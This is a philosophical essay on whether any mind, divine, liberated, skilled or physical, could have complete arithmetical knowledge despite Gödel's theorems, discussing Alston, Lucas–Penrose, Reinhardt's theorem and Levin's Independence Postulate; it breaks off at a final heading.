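In *Does God Have Beliefs?* (1986), the philosopher of religion William Alston argues that God knows everything without believing anything. He gives two accounts of how this could be and doesn't choose between them.

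According to Thomas Aquinas, God is absolutely simple, so his knowledge has no parts. We know that a rose is red by joining a subject to a predicate, but God knows all things in a single act, by knowing his own essence. Alston compares this to first seeing a room, before picking out separate facts such as that the table is darker than the chair. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a first glance is poorer than the knowledge that develops from it, while God's intuition should be richer. He also argues, without relying on the doctrine of simplicity, that God's knowledge isn't divided into separate facts. He says people divide reality this way because they can't take in a concrete thing whole and because they need separate premises to draw inferences, and God has neither limitation.

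On the other account, God's knowledge does consist of separate items, each of them knowledge that something is so, but each item is an immediate awareness of a fact rather than a belief. Unlike a belief, which would be the same state even if it were false, such awareness can't exist without the fact. Many philosophers object that being aware that x is P requires applying the concept P to x, which is already judging that x is P. Alston accepts this for humans but denies it for God, because he thinks an infallible being can apply a concept without being in a state that could have been false. Travis Dickinson has proposed instead that God is acquainted with a fact, a corresponding thought, and the correspondence between them. *Divine knowledge as direct awareness* (2020) defends Alston's simpler account.

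Alston wanted to solve puzzles about God's foreknowledge and changelessness, not to answer Gödel. For that purpose, removing beliefs achieves little if separate facts remain. Grim's Divine Liar, a sentence stating that X does not believe it, is harmless to a being without beliefs. But we can reword it:

(W) X is not aware that W is true.

Suppose W is false. Then X is aware that W is true. But X can be aware of this only if W is true, so W can't be false. If W is true, X is unaware of at least one truth. The account taken from Aquinas may have a reply, because on that account X is not aware *that* anything is so.

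### Liberation in Advaita Vedānta

Advaita Vedānta is a school of Indian philosophy whose best-known teacher is Śaṅkara. It teaches that the self is identical with Brahman, the one reality, and that liberation, or *mokṣa*, consists in realising this. Ordinary knowledge involves a knower, an act of knowing and a thing known, but in *mokṣa* the three are no longer distinct.

A defender can argue that this state is complete knowledge and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. A formal system treats everything as an object, even its own proofs, which it represents by numbers. It never includes the subject who understands those numbers. The Gödel sentence depends on this because it is a statement in the system about the system as an object. If there is no division between knower and known, there is no separate object for such a sentence to describe, and no code can replace first-hand experience.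 The defender has to show only that this state can be described without contradiction, not that anyone has reached it.

The philosopher Daya Krishna doubted even that. If *mokṣa* is not a cognitive state, he asked, how can there be knowledge of it? One answer is that we can identify the self by elimination, setting aside everything that is not the self. Elimination works when we already know the range of possibilities. Someone who knows which ten colours of chalk are in a box can infer the colour of the last one after seeing the other nine. It is much less clear that we know the range of possibilities for all of reality.

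Some defenders add that the liberated person would become a universal truth machine, a device that answers every question correctly. This conflicts with their claim that there is no second being, since there would then be nobody to ask a question and no means of answering it. Advaita Vision's blog post on Śaṅkara, *Does the Jñānī see the world when he is Paramātmā?*, argues that the relation between knower, means of knowledge and object no longer holds after realisation, so the liberated person does not, strictly, know objects at all. On this reading, *mokṣa* may be complete in that it lacks nothing, but this differs from the completeness of a theory of arithmetic and doesn't imply that the liberated person knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

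### Knowing how

Skill is a more ordinary example. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several of his arguments. Suppose acting intelligently always required considering a proposition first. We can consider a proposition intelligently or stupidly, so considering it intelligently would require considering another one first, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle also adapted a story by Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise "if those premises are true, so is the conclusion". The student accepts it and still doesn't see. More premises of this kind won't help him, because he lacks the ability to infer.

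The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit* and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a familiar face among thousands, for instance, but usually can't explain how.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Roughly, someone knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. The obvious objection is that a pupil can know this and still be unable to swim, for instance if her instructor points to a swimmer and tells her, correctly, that she could swim like that. Defenders of the theory answer that she doesn't represent the method in a suitably practical way. Critics find this obscure, so Carlotta Pavese explains it by comparing it to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that the system can execute, and anyone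 who represents a task in this way can therefore perform it. The reply to Ryle's regress is that we can use knowledge without considering any proposition, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take Stanley and Williamson's proposal seriously. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls it highly contested, with later alternatives on both sides. But the dispute makes little difference to claims of complete knowledge. On Stanley and Williamson's view, a skill is knowledge of a proposition, though perhaps not one that words can convey to somebody without the skill. Ryle denies that a skill is knowledge of a proposition, but even if he is right, exercising the skill may still produce answers.

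Ryle's point about inference also applies to the systems Gödel studied. PA's rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B" is not one of its axioms, and a machine can apply the rule without being given a sentence that instructs it to. Part of the "knowledge" in an ordinary formal system is therefore an ability. Gödel's theorem is about what the axioms and rules yield together, so the system is incomplete even with this ability.

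### The answer set

Expert chick sexers sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, and some can't explain how they do it. We can still check each verdict against the chick's actual sex. We can imagine a woman with a similar gift for arithmetic. She reads an arithmetical sentence, and if it is true, she feels warm and nods. The state that produces the warmth may contain nothing like a sentence or a proof, but the sentences she would nod to form a set, her answer set.

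Gödel's and Tarski's theorems apply to this set. The proofs depend only on which sentences are in the set, not on whether they come from a feeling of warmth, a book, the weights of a neural network or an intuition of the divine essence. A nonlinguistic source could help her escape Gödel's theorem only if it made her set of answers impossible for any algorithm to list, which would need a separate argument. The chick sexer's skill shows that people can know things they can't put into words, but an algorithm might still reproduce the chick sexer's verdicts.

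If the knower can answer questions, the theorems apply to the answers. If not, the defender still has to explain what "complete" means, because completeness in Gödel's sense is a property of sets of sentences.

Alexander's *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* gives a precise version of the answer set for idealised machines. It uses the language of arithmetic with an added operator K for "I know that". A machine knows a sentence of this language if it would eventually list the sentence when commanded to list all the sentences it knows. The machine responds according to its own understanding of "know", not ours, so the definition is not circular. Similarly, we can define "the 0⁰ of this calculator" as whatever the calculator displays for 0⁰, which is 1 on some calculators and an error message on others. Alexander's definition also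 doesn't refer to storage. A definition based on the contents of "Memory Bank 35" would be useless for a machine without that memory bank.

Results about knowers then become results about lists. For example, "the machine knows only truths" means that everything on its list is true. Alexander uses this approach to apply William Reinhardt's theorem that an idealised machine cannot know both which program it is and that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson proved that it can consistently know that it is *some* program, and Alexander later showed that a truthful machine can know its own code if it doesn't know that it is truthful. These results hold whether or not the machine stores sentences.

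Alexander considers a simpler definition, that a machine knows A if it would say yes when asked whether it knows A. He rejects it with the following argument.

1. Suppose a machine answers every such question with yes or no, and never says yes to a falsehood.
2. If it said yes to every theorem of PA, we could use it to decide whether any given program halts, because PA proves that a program halts whenever it does. No algorithm can decide this, so the machine fails to say yes to some theorem of PA.
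3. Choose such a theorem with the shortest possible proof. Either it is an axiom, or it follows in one step from two theorems with shorter proofs, to which the machine says yes.

So the machine either doesn't know an axiom of PA or fails to draw a one-step inference. Alexander concludes that yes-or-no answers are a poor standard for an ideal knower. But the difficulty arises only because the machine must always reply. If it were allowed to search forever without replying, it could say yes to exactly the theorems of PA. For a complete and consistent knower, the two definitions agree. Someone who can list everything she knows can answer a question about A by waiting until either A or its negation appears on the list.

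The answers don't have to be sentences. We can restate Gödel's argument as a measurement problem with two agents. Alice must predict whether Bob will press a button. Bob can find out her prediction before he acts, and he presses the button exactly when she predicts that he won't, so her prediction is always wrong. She can predict by nodding or by placing a bet, and she can have any kind of insight into Bob, as long as he can read her prediction and act on it. We get Gödel's theorem when Alice is an algorithm that lists the theorems of a sound theory and Bob is a program that halts exactly when "Bob never halts" appears on the list. In that case Bob never halts, but the theory can't prove it.

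### What red looks like

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour, but when she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she would have affirmed the same sentences about light, eyes and brains before and after seeing it, her answer set for these subjects has not changed, although she seems to know more. This case helps the defender because it suggests that an answer set can leave out some knowledge.

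We can detect part of the difference with questions that include samples. On her first day outside, Mary can't tell by looking which of several unlabelled patches is red, but later she can. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, think she gains only the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the colour. If so, a suitable range of tasks would test for it. Others think she also learns a fact or becomes acquainted with a quality, and no test of her performance would settle whether she does.

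However, seeing red doesn't fill a gap in Mary's arithmetic. If her answer set omits a true arithmetical sentence that she understands, her knowledge is incomplete, whatever else she is acquainted with. Complete knowledge of a subject that we can state in sentences therefore requires a complete answer set, even if knowing everything requires more.

### First-person knowledge

In Perry's supermarket example, a shopper realises that he is the one spilling sugar, and Grim argues that nobody else can know what he then knows. Grim also treats this as a separate piece of knowledge because it explains why the shopper stops and tidies up, which knowing that a certain man is making a mess would not, and because it is what the shopper is ashamed of. The same applies to "now", since knowing that a meeting starts at noon doesn't make anyone hurry unless they also know that it is now noon.

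Yujin Nagasawa has proposed that a being is omniscient if it knows everything that a being of its kind can know. Grim objects that a stone, which can't know anything, would then be omniscient. Alston instead considers how a timeless God could know that the sun is shining *now*. If God's knowledge isn't divided into propositions, we can't point to a proposition that he misses. We can only ask whether he can intuit the same concrete scene, and nothing in it seems unavailable to him. A believer could say the same of the supermarket, which contains a man, a torn sack and a trail of sugar, but no object corresponding to "it's me".

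Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues instead that the objects of knowledge are properties, because propositions, which he takes to be sets of possible worlds, can't account for all knowledge and properties can. On this view, the shopper makes his discovery by ascribing to himself the property of making a mess. Lewis imagines two gods, one on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each knows every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which god he is. Robert Stalnaker thinks that such gods are impossible, because ignorance of one's own place in the world must involve ignorance of some ordinary proposition.

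Torre argues in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being* that Lewis's theory allows two senses in which someone else can know what the shopper knows, and that one of them is compatible with omniscience. He rejects Edward Wierenga's rival defence, which relies on special first-person propositions.

Questions work fairly well as a test in these cases. Suppose we ask the shopper and an all-knowing bystander, "Are you making a mess?" He can correctly answer yes, and she can correctly answer no. If we ask one of Lewis's gods whether he is on the tallest mountain, he doesn't know, so the question reveals ignorance that a list of the propositions he knows would not show. An answer set for sentences with "I", "here" and "now" must therefore belong to a particular speaker, place and time. The bystander could answer every such question correctly and still lack the knowledge that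 Grim attributes to the shopper. Grim can deny that she is omniscient, but he can't name a question that she would get wrong because she lacks that knowledge.

### A knower who declines to answer

Alexander stipulates that his machines obey every command and never tire, so a being who understands every question but refuses to answer doesn't fit his definition. We might include in her answer set whatever she would affirm if she were willing. This works for arithmetic, but her willingness could change other facts. For example, while she is silent, she knows that she has never answered a question, but affirming this in answer to a question would make it false.

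In such cases, a better choice is the set of sentences that she understands and knows to be true. If she doesn't reveal these sentences, a test is impossible, but they still form a set, so her silence does not make the theorems inapplicable.

Silence sometimes helps. If Alice makes no prediction, Bob doesn't press the button, because he presses it only when she predicts that he won't. Alice can know this because she knows his rule and intends to stay silent, but she can't tell him in advance. Suppose instead that Bob presses the button exactly when Alice *knows* that he won't. If she knew that he wouldn't press it, he would, which is a contradiction because she can't know something false. So she doesn't know it, he doesn't press the button, and she misses a truth even if she stays silent.

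A follower of Aquinas can answer that no button could respond to God's knowledge, and that God doesn't know *that* Bob will do one thing or another. But on this view God still misses nothing that we could state, because his intuition of his own essence contains it all. We can then replace W with the sentence "God's intuition does not contain the truth of this sentence." If that sentence were false, the intuition would contain its truth, so it would be true. It is therefore true, and the intuition doesn't contain its truth. The follower of Aquinas can block this argument by restricting what such sentences may refer to, as Tarski did for truth. He can also deny that there is a fact about whether the intuition contains a given truth, but then "God misses nothing" no longer has a clear meaning.

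### Completeness without questions

Defenders of nonlinguistic knowledge can still argue that knowledge includes more than answers to questions, and the theorems give critics no reason to deny this. Critics can argue that this additional knowledge doesn't help someone who claims to know all of arithmetic. The defenders would have a stronger case if they could explain completeness without mentioning questions.

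They might define a complete knower as someone acquainted with every thing there is, rather than someone who knows every fact. This definition is intelligible, but being acquainted with things doesn't guarantee knowing the facts about them. A person can see every tree in an orchard at a glance without knowing whether the number of trees is odd. Likewise, someone acquainted with all the natural numbers at once might still not know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. If we add that she does know this, and every other arithmetical truth, through her acquaintance with the numbers, then she has an answer set.

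Completeness of skill is more promising. A skill is complete over a range of tasks if its owner would succeed at all of them. For some ranges this is possible and even computable. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions, so a large enough table could list a best move for each.

The old limits also apply to other ranges, even when no sentences are used. Suppose an agent is given cards with polynomial equations on them. For each card, she must put marbles into bowls, one bowl for each unknown, so that the numbers of marbles solve the equation. If the equation has no solution in natural numbers, she must turn the bowls upside down. An algorithm that always told her correctly what to do would decide which equations have solutions, and no algorithm can do this. Her skill could therefore be complete only if it were nonrecursive, just like complete knowledge of arithmetic.

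We also can't widen the range to every task that somebody can perform. For example, suppose the task is to announce, before Bob acts, whether he will press the button. Bob responds only to Alice's announcements, so Carol can do this if she knows what Alice will say, but Alice can't, however skilled she is.

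## Whether any mind or process could hold complete nonrecursive knowledge

True arithmetic exists as a set of sentences, but it doesn't follow that anyone could know all of them. To answer every arithmetical question correctly, a person would need an ability that no algorithm has. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematicians have abilities that no algorithm has, and the physicist Roger Penrose has defended a similar argument since 1989.

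### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, a blog post from 2025, presents Lucas's argument in roughly this form:

1. Let S be the set of mathematical sentences that a certain mathematician accepts. S includes the axioms of PA.
2. Suppose that her mind is equivalent to a machine. Then an algorithm can list S.
3. The consequences of S therefore form an r.e. extension of PA, and by Gödel's first theorem there is a true sentence G that does not follow from S.
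4. She can go through Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she accepts G, and G belongs to S. This contradicts line 3, so her mind is not equivalent to a machine.

Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, reports that most philosophers and logicians find such arguments unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. The weakest premise seems to be line 4. Gödel's reasoning proves only that G is true *if* S is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Knowing this conditional gives the mathematician no advantage, since a machine that lists the consequences of S also lists the sentence "if S is consistent, then G". To conclude G, she must also know that S is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem the arithmetical sentence expressing the consistency of S does not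 follow from S.

She might try to answer each machine proposed as a model of her mind with a sentence that the machine cannot prove. An algorithm can produce such sentences for all the consistent machines. But Cheng, building on work by Stanisław Krajewski, shows that anyone who follows such an algorithm contradicts herself. If an algorithm produces her replies, some machine k lists exactly those replies. Suppose they are consistent. Then k is consistent, so her reply to k is a sentence that k does not list. But k lists all her replies, so her replies cannot be consistent. She can avoid this only by not replying to inconsistent machines, and no algorithm can separate them from the consistent ones. If we assume that she can always tell them apart, we have already assumed that she is not a machine.

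Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning supports only the weaker claim that if a person is a machine, she cannot know which one. Suppose she is certain that her beliefs are consistent. As with Turing's progressions, an arithmetical statement of consistency has to refer to a program. If she doesn't know which program lists her beliefs, she cannot tell which arithmetical sentence expresses their consistency, so she cannot find the Gödel sentence G.

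### Machines that know about themselves

William Reinhardt turned a claim like Benacerraf's into a theorem, which Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, states in a system called epistemic arithmetic. This is PA with an added operator K for "the machine knows that". The machine knows all logical truths and draws all logical conclusions from what it knows. Whatever it knows is true, and when it knows something, it knows that it knows it. It also knows these principles and the axioms of PA. For a formula φ(x), the claim that the machine knows its own program is

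there is an e such that K(for all x: Kφ(x) ↔ program e lists x).

To see why this leads to a contradiction, let φ(x) be "program x runs forever". Since the machine knows e, it can describe a program d that watches the output of e and halts if the number d appears. The machine then knows that d halts exactly if the machine knows that d runs forever. It reasons: "If I knew that d runs forever, d would halt. But whatever I know is true, so d would also run forever. So I don't know it, and therefore d runs forever." The machine now knows that d runs forever, so d halts, and the machine knows a falsehood.

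The contradiction disappears if the machine knows only that it has some program:

K(there is an e such that, for all x: Kφ(x) ↔ program e lists x).

It can no longer describe d, because it doesn't know which e to watch. Reinhardt conjectured that this weaker claim is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture using results about ordinal numbers. A machine can therefore know both that it is truthful and that it is a machine. Anyone who argues from "I know that my mathematical knowledge is true" to "I am not a machine" needs a premise that epistemic arithmetic does not supply.

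Alexander instead lets the machine know its program but not its own truthfulness. For each number n, he takes a set of axioms that includes PA, most of the principles about knowledge and the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n lists. An algorithm can turn n into a program that lists the consequences of these axioms. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that for some n, this program lists exactly what program n lists, so the machine's statement about its own program is true. The machine's other axioms are also true, so it knows only truths. But it does not know the general principle that whatever it knows is true, so it can't complete the reasoning about d and never learns that d runs forever.

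These reasoners are idealised, and critics of Lucas often point out that real ones make mistakes. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) gives a related limit for agents who may be fallible. If an agent can correctly prove certain facts about how well a piece of software solves halting problems, it can also prove that there is a halting problem that it settles correctly by proof and the software does not. It follows that no agent can correctly prove these facts about software that matches its own ability.

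### Whether the argument uses a coherent notion of knowledge

Schwarz's own objection is that Lucas assumes we can reason coherently about our mathematical attitudes. The Knower paradox gives a reason to doubt this. In the paradox, a sentence follows from premises that a reasoner seems to know, yet the reasoner cannot know the sentence. Schwarz thinks the easiest way out is to deny that going through a proof from known premises always gives knowledge, but line 4 of Lucas's argument relies on nearly the same principle being denied here.

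Schwarz also gives a version about belief, which does not assume that her beliefs are true. If an algorithm can list her mathematical beliefs and they are consistent with PA, then by Löb's theorem they cannot include the sentence that no contradiction follows from them in PA. Schwarz sketches how to weaken the first assumption. Instead of the algorithm, it seems enough that whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it, and that she accepts this principle about herself. If the sketch is right, a nonrecursive mind that is aware of its own beliefs has the same difficulty as a machine. Chao and Seraji's completion of PA, which proves its own consistency, is not a counterexample, because it does not satisfy the corresponding condition on provability.

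Schwarz concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, as he thinks our concept of truth is, and that no serious philosophical argument should depend on them. A commenter replies that the argument about knowledge may just be the liar paradox. If we replace "she knows A" with "A is true and the sky is blue", a similar derivation leads to the absurd conclusion that the sky isn't blue. Schwarz accepts that this makes paradoxes about knowledge less surprising, which is partly why he is interested in belief. He also concedes a gap in his argument about belief, since believing "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not the same as believing the formal sentence.

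Lucas could answer that his G is a sentence of pure arithmetic and does not mention knowledge. He would be right, but to learn that G is true, a knower needs the premise that her beliefs are consistent, and Schwarz's doubts apply to that premise.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel did not think that his theorems alone refute mechanism. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about polynomial equations that no human mind could ever solve. His argument is about an idealised mind that makes no mistakes and has unlimited time. If a machine could list everything such a mind can prove, Gödel's theorem would give a truth that the mind can't prove. According to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, scholars agree that this argument is definitive, but the literature has no compelling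 evidence for or against either alternative.

If the mind is equivalent to a machine, that machine is, in Gödel's words, "unable to understand completely its own functioning" (quoted in *The Code of Mathematics*). Gödel also allowed that both alternatives might be true, so that the mind would surpass every machine and still be unable to solve some problems. Complete knowledge of arithmetic requires that the mind surpass every machine and that there be no problems it is unable to solve. Lucas argues only that the mind surpasses every machine.

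*Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) also points out that idealising a mind may introduce noncomputability that was not there before. A machine that may revise its answers, as in Shoenfield's lemma, can start by answering that every program runs forever, then change its answer for each program that halts. Its final answers solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So if we define an idealised mathematician's knowledge as the opinions she would settle on after unlimited correction, that knowledge might be nonrecursive even if her brain works like a computer. In that case it would still be incomplete, because an arithmetical formula defines the answers a machine eventually settles on.

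### Penrose's case

In *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) says that Gödel's theorems provide "a strong case for human understanding being something essentially non-computable". He considers an algorithm meant to contain every method by which humans can establish Π1 sentences, such as Fermat's last theorem. If we trust the algorithm, we must also trust that the formal system behind it is consistent. That consistency claim is another Π1 sentence, which the algorithm cannot establish. Penrose concludes that if we know and trust a procedure, we can establish a sentence that it cannot.

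Penrose answers the objection that mathematicians make errors by saying that errors can be corrected and that what matters is the ideal of truth by which mathematicians judge their work. But the self-correcting machine above shows that a mechanical process of correction can reach a noncomputable ideal. Another objection is that the algorithm for human understanding might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. Penrose replies that size doesn't matter in principle, just as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes covers numbers too large to write down.

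The third objection, which Penrose finds more relevant and which Gödel shared, is that we may not know which algorithm we are using. Penrose's reply relies on evolution rather than logic, and stresses "the extraordinary improbability of the needed algorithmic action arising in our heads". His example is Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers, many of which grow enormously at first, all eventually reach zero. PA cannot prove this, but people can understand why it is true. Penrose argues that our remote ancestors would have gained nothing from an algorithm capable of such insights.

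The example does not show that human understanding goes beyond machines. Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, but the standard axioms of set theory can, and a machine can list what follows from them. Penrose thinks that evolution favoured conscious understanding because it is generally useful, and that we later applied it to mathematics. A mechanist can say the same of a general computable ability to reason.

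Penrose accepts that the known equations of physics seem to be essentially computable, so he looks for the noncomputable element in laws that nobody has discovered yet. In quantum theory, a system can be in a superposition of several states, but a measurement finds only one of them. He proposes that a superposition of two different distributions of mass decays by itself in a time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E_G,

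where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two distributions. Standard theory leaves the outcome to chance. Penrose suggests that in the brain it depends instead on "some subtle non-computational decision". He and Stuart Hameroff locate the process in microtubules, tiny structures inside nerve cells. He admits that this needs quantum effects at body temperature far beyond what standard calculations allow, and in 2012 he cited some preliminary experiments as encouragement.

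Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't give anyone complete knowledge. Someone who knows PA, all true Π1 sentences and what follows from them knows more than any machine can list, but she still misses some true Π2 sentence. Penrose similarly argues that an oracle that decides every Π1 sentence is not a good enough model of human insight, because a Gödel-style argument takes us beyond it. He then considers a "cautious oracle", which can be asked about a Πn sentence for any n and may answer truthfully, report that it can't answer, or run forever. He says we can go beyond this oracle too.

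If an oracle answered every arithmetical question correctly, however, this last step would produce a truth about programs that consult the oracle, rather than an arithmetical truth that the oracle misses. The language of arithmetic cannot express all truths about such programs. Penrose's argument therefore doesn't rule out complete arithmetical knowledge. But he credits minds only with a "never-ending capability" of going beyond what they have already understood, which doesn't mean that they have reached every truth. Faizal and colleagues rely on Penrose for the non-algorithmic understanding in their Meta-Theory, so they don't get completeness from him.

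### Levin's theorem

Gödel hoped that mathematicians could overcome incompleteness by finding new axioms. In a text from about 1961, he wrote that reflecting on the meaning of basic notions keeps making new axioms evident, and that his theorems do not rule out solving every clear yes-or-no question this way. In *Forbidden Information*, first presented in 2002, Levin calls this a loophole in the incompleteness theorem and tries to close it. He asks whether any realistic method, mechanical or not, could produce a consistent completion of PA, even one that contains falsehoods. True arithmetic is one such completion, so a negative answer would rule out producing it too.

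A task that no algorithm can do may still be possible by other means. No algorithm can produce long strings that cannot be compressed to half their length, but throwing dice almost always does. Levin mentions an artificial r.e. theory that has no r.e. consistent completion, though choosing one axiom at random from each of a series of pairs completes it with probability 99%. For PA, however, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare showed in 1972 that no combination of algorithms and dice produces a completion with positive probability. That leaves methods that are neither algorithmic nor random, such as Gödel's insight into new axioms.

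To cover these, Levin measures information. Let K(x) now stand for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, counting only programs that mark their own end. The *mutual information* of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. An algorithm that processes x cannot increase the information x has about y by more than a small constant, and a random process gains k bits only with a probability of about 2^−k.

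The theorem concerns numbers such as Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a program halts if we choose its bits by tossing a coin. The first n bits of Ω are practically incompressible, and they are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, give a version for Ω. For every consistent completion of PA and every n, some finite part of the completion has at least n − O(log n) bits of mutual information with the first n bits of Ω, where O(log n) grows no faster than a multiple of log n. The whole completion therefore has infinite mutual information with Ω.

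Levin's proof uses a program P that outputs 0 or 1 on some inputs and may run forever on others. Any completion of PA gives a full table of answers for P, because for each input it contains either the sentence that P outputs 1 or its negation. When P outputs a bit, the table is right. Levin gives each possible table for the n-bit inputs a weight that measures how easily algorithms and chance can produce it. The weights add up to at most 1.

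Levin designs P to make the possible tables hard to produce. P goes through the n-bit inputs in order. At each one, it waits until the remaining tables with a 0 there, or those with a 1 there, have a total weight above 2^−n. It then outputs the opposite bit, which eliminates them. Each output removes more than 2^−n of a total weight that is at most 1, so P must get stuck before it finishes all 2^n inputs. The tables that remain then have a total weight of at most 2 × 2^−n, and every completion of PA gives one of them. Anyone who knew where P gets stuck could concentrate on these tables and make each one about 2^n times easier to produce. Each of these tables therefore shares about n bits of information with the place where P gets stuck, and slightly more than n bits of Ω are enough to compute that place.

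A completion can contain this information about Ω without letting us extract it. Levin credits Andrei Muchnik with observing that only a computable sequence can be computed from *every* completion, so Ω, which is not computable, cannot be computed from all of them. To recover bits of Ω from some completions, we would also need to know how complex parts of the completion are. But a person who knew all of true arithmetic could tell us each bit, because "the i-th bit of Ω is 1" is an arithmetical sentence.

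*ASL Annual Meeting*, a reply on a mailing list for logicians, broadly agrees with Levin's argument but asks whether it proves more than the known theorems about random oracles. The argument does prove more, because it covers every completion, however somebody obtains it.

### The Independence Postulate

Levin's theorem doesn't say that nobody can have a completion of PA. It says how much information about Ω a completion must contain. To conclude that nobody can have one, Levin adds the *Independence Postulate*. Suppose that an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and that k bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Then, for some small constant c,

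I(X : Y) < n + k + c.

Suppose that someone who knows true arithmetic writes down the first 10,000 bits of Ω. A short formula defines these bits, and a short address, such as the person's street and the date, locates the sheet of paper. But the bits on the paper carry about 10,000 bits of information about Ω, so the postulate rules this out. A longer address won't help much. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (Epstein, 2023) compares the width of the observable universe with the size of a transistor and concludes that nothing in nature needs an address of more than a thousand bits.

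Levin says that the postulate is unprovable and compares it to the principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat. He argues for it on the grounds that science explains complicated processes by simpler ones, which are deterministic or random, and neither kind can increase information about a particular mathematical sequence. A process that did so would have to involve an elementary source of information with no further explanation. Levin admits that nobody can rule out such sources, but he does not expect to find one.

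Levin claimed that the task is impossible whatever methods are allowed. The logician Stephen Simpson objected that the methods might include an oracle for the halting problem. Levin replied, in a message that Davis (2003) posted for him in *Re: Message from Leonid Levin*, that he allowed even the oracle at Delphi but would doubt its claims to inside information. This answer relies on the postulate, because the theorem does not rule out a halting oracle. A completion computed with the oracle's help would contain just the information that the theorem requires.

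Porter (2015), in *Mutual Information, the Independence Postulate, and Depth*, accepts the theorem but questions the postulate. He asks why this definition of mutual information is the right one, and what makes a sequence physically obtainable. Some noncomputable sequences are limits of procedures that a machine could run, such as the one that keeps correcting its answers about halting. Levin could reply that we can never learn from running the procedure which answers are final. Porter also objects that the postulate excludes every physical process that could decide the halting problem, and that "such a strong conclusion ought not come for free". This objection seems right. The postulate is a reasonable extrapolation from the processes we understand, but for someone who believes in noncomputable physics it assumes the point at issue.

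### What a defender of noncomputable physics would deny

Penrose can accept Levin's theorem but reject the postulate. If superpositions in the brain decay according to a noncomputable law, that law could be an elementary source of the kind Levin hopes to exclude. A defender of this view would then have to state the law, since Penrose suggests only where it might be found.

The postulate would apply to a mind's answers even if the mind itself were exempt because it isn't physical. If a nonphysical mind dictates the bits of Ω, the written bits are in the physical world and have a short address. So anyone who defends complete knowledge by appealing to a nonphysical mind must also reject the postulate, unless the mind never communicates its knowledge.

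Epstein argues that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, also conflicts with the postulate. If a physicist measures the spins of m electrons and writes 0 or 1 for each, then in one branch the results are exactly the first m bits of Ω. That branch has a weight of only 2^−m, but it exists under this interpretation. A supporter of many worlds could reply that the postulate holds if an address also specifies the branch, which takes about m more bits. In any case, the physicist in that branch can't tell that her results match Ω, so she hasn't learned anything about which programs halt.

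A process that broke the postulate might still fall far short of true arithmetic. With a device that decides the halting problem, we could compute a Lindenbaum completion of PA, which answers every question but gets some wrong. A device that used any other noncomputable law we can state in the language of arithmetic would also fall short, because its answers would be definable in arithmetic, and true arithmetic is not. To get all of true arithmetic, the defender needs a law that no arithmetical formula can express, or a physical constant whose digits are not definable in arithmetic, like the infinitely precise weights in some theoretical models of neural networks.

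## Testing a claim of complete knowledge by asking questions

Someone might own a device that gives noncomputable answers before anyone has found the physical law behind it. In his 1958 textbook *Computability and Unsolvability*, the logician Martin Davis asked how we could ever rule out that someone, perhaps visitors from another planet, will hand us such a device. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) look for tests we could then run on it. Hypercomputation means computing something no algorithm can. They treat the device as a black box, so we can question it, read its answers and time them, but we can't look inside.

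One natural test is to give the box problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding truth values that make a logical formula with thousands of variables true. Even if the box succeeds every time, it may not be an oracle. As the programmer Hal Finney pointed out in a 2005 mailing-list message, *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, its makers may just have found a fast ordinary algorithm for NP problems, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and Finney finds one much easier to imagine than an oracle.

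Leitsch and colleagues also consider asking for the first bits of Chaitin's Ω and running statistical tests of randomness on them, but bits from fair coin flips would pass those tests too. A better test uses questions that people have already settled, some with short proofs and some with very long ones. If the box answers them all correctly, and its speed doesn't depend on the length of the proofs, it probably isn't searching for proofs, though it could still contain a list of the known answers.

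### What a run of correct answers shows

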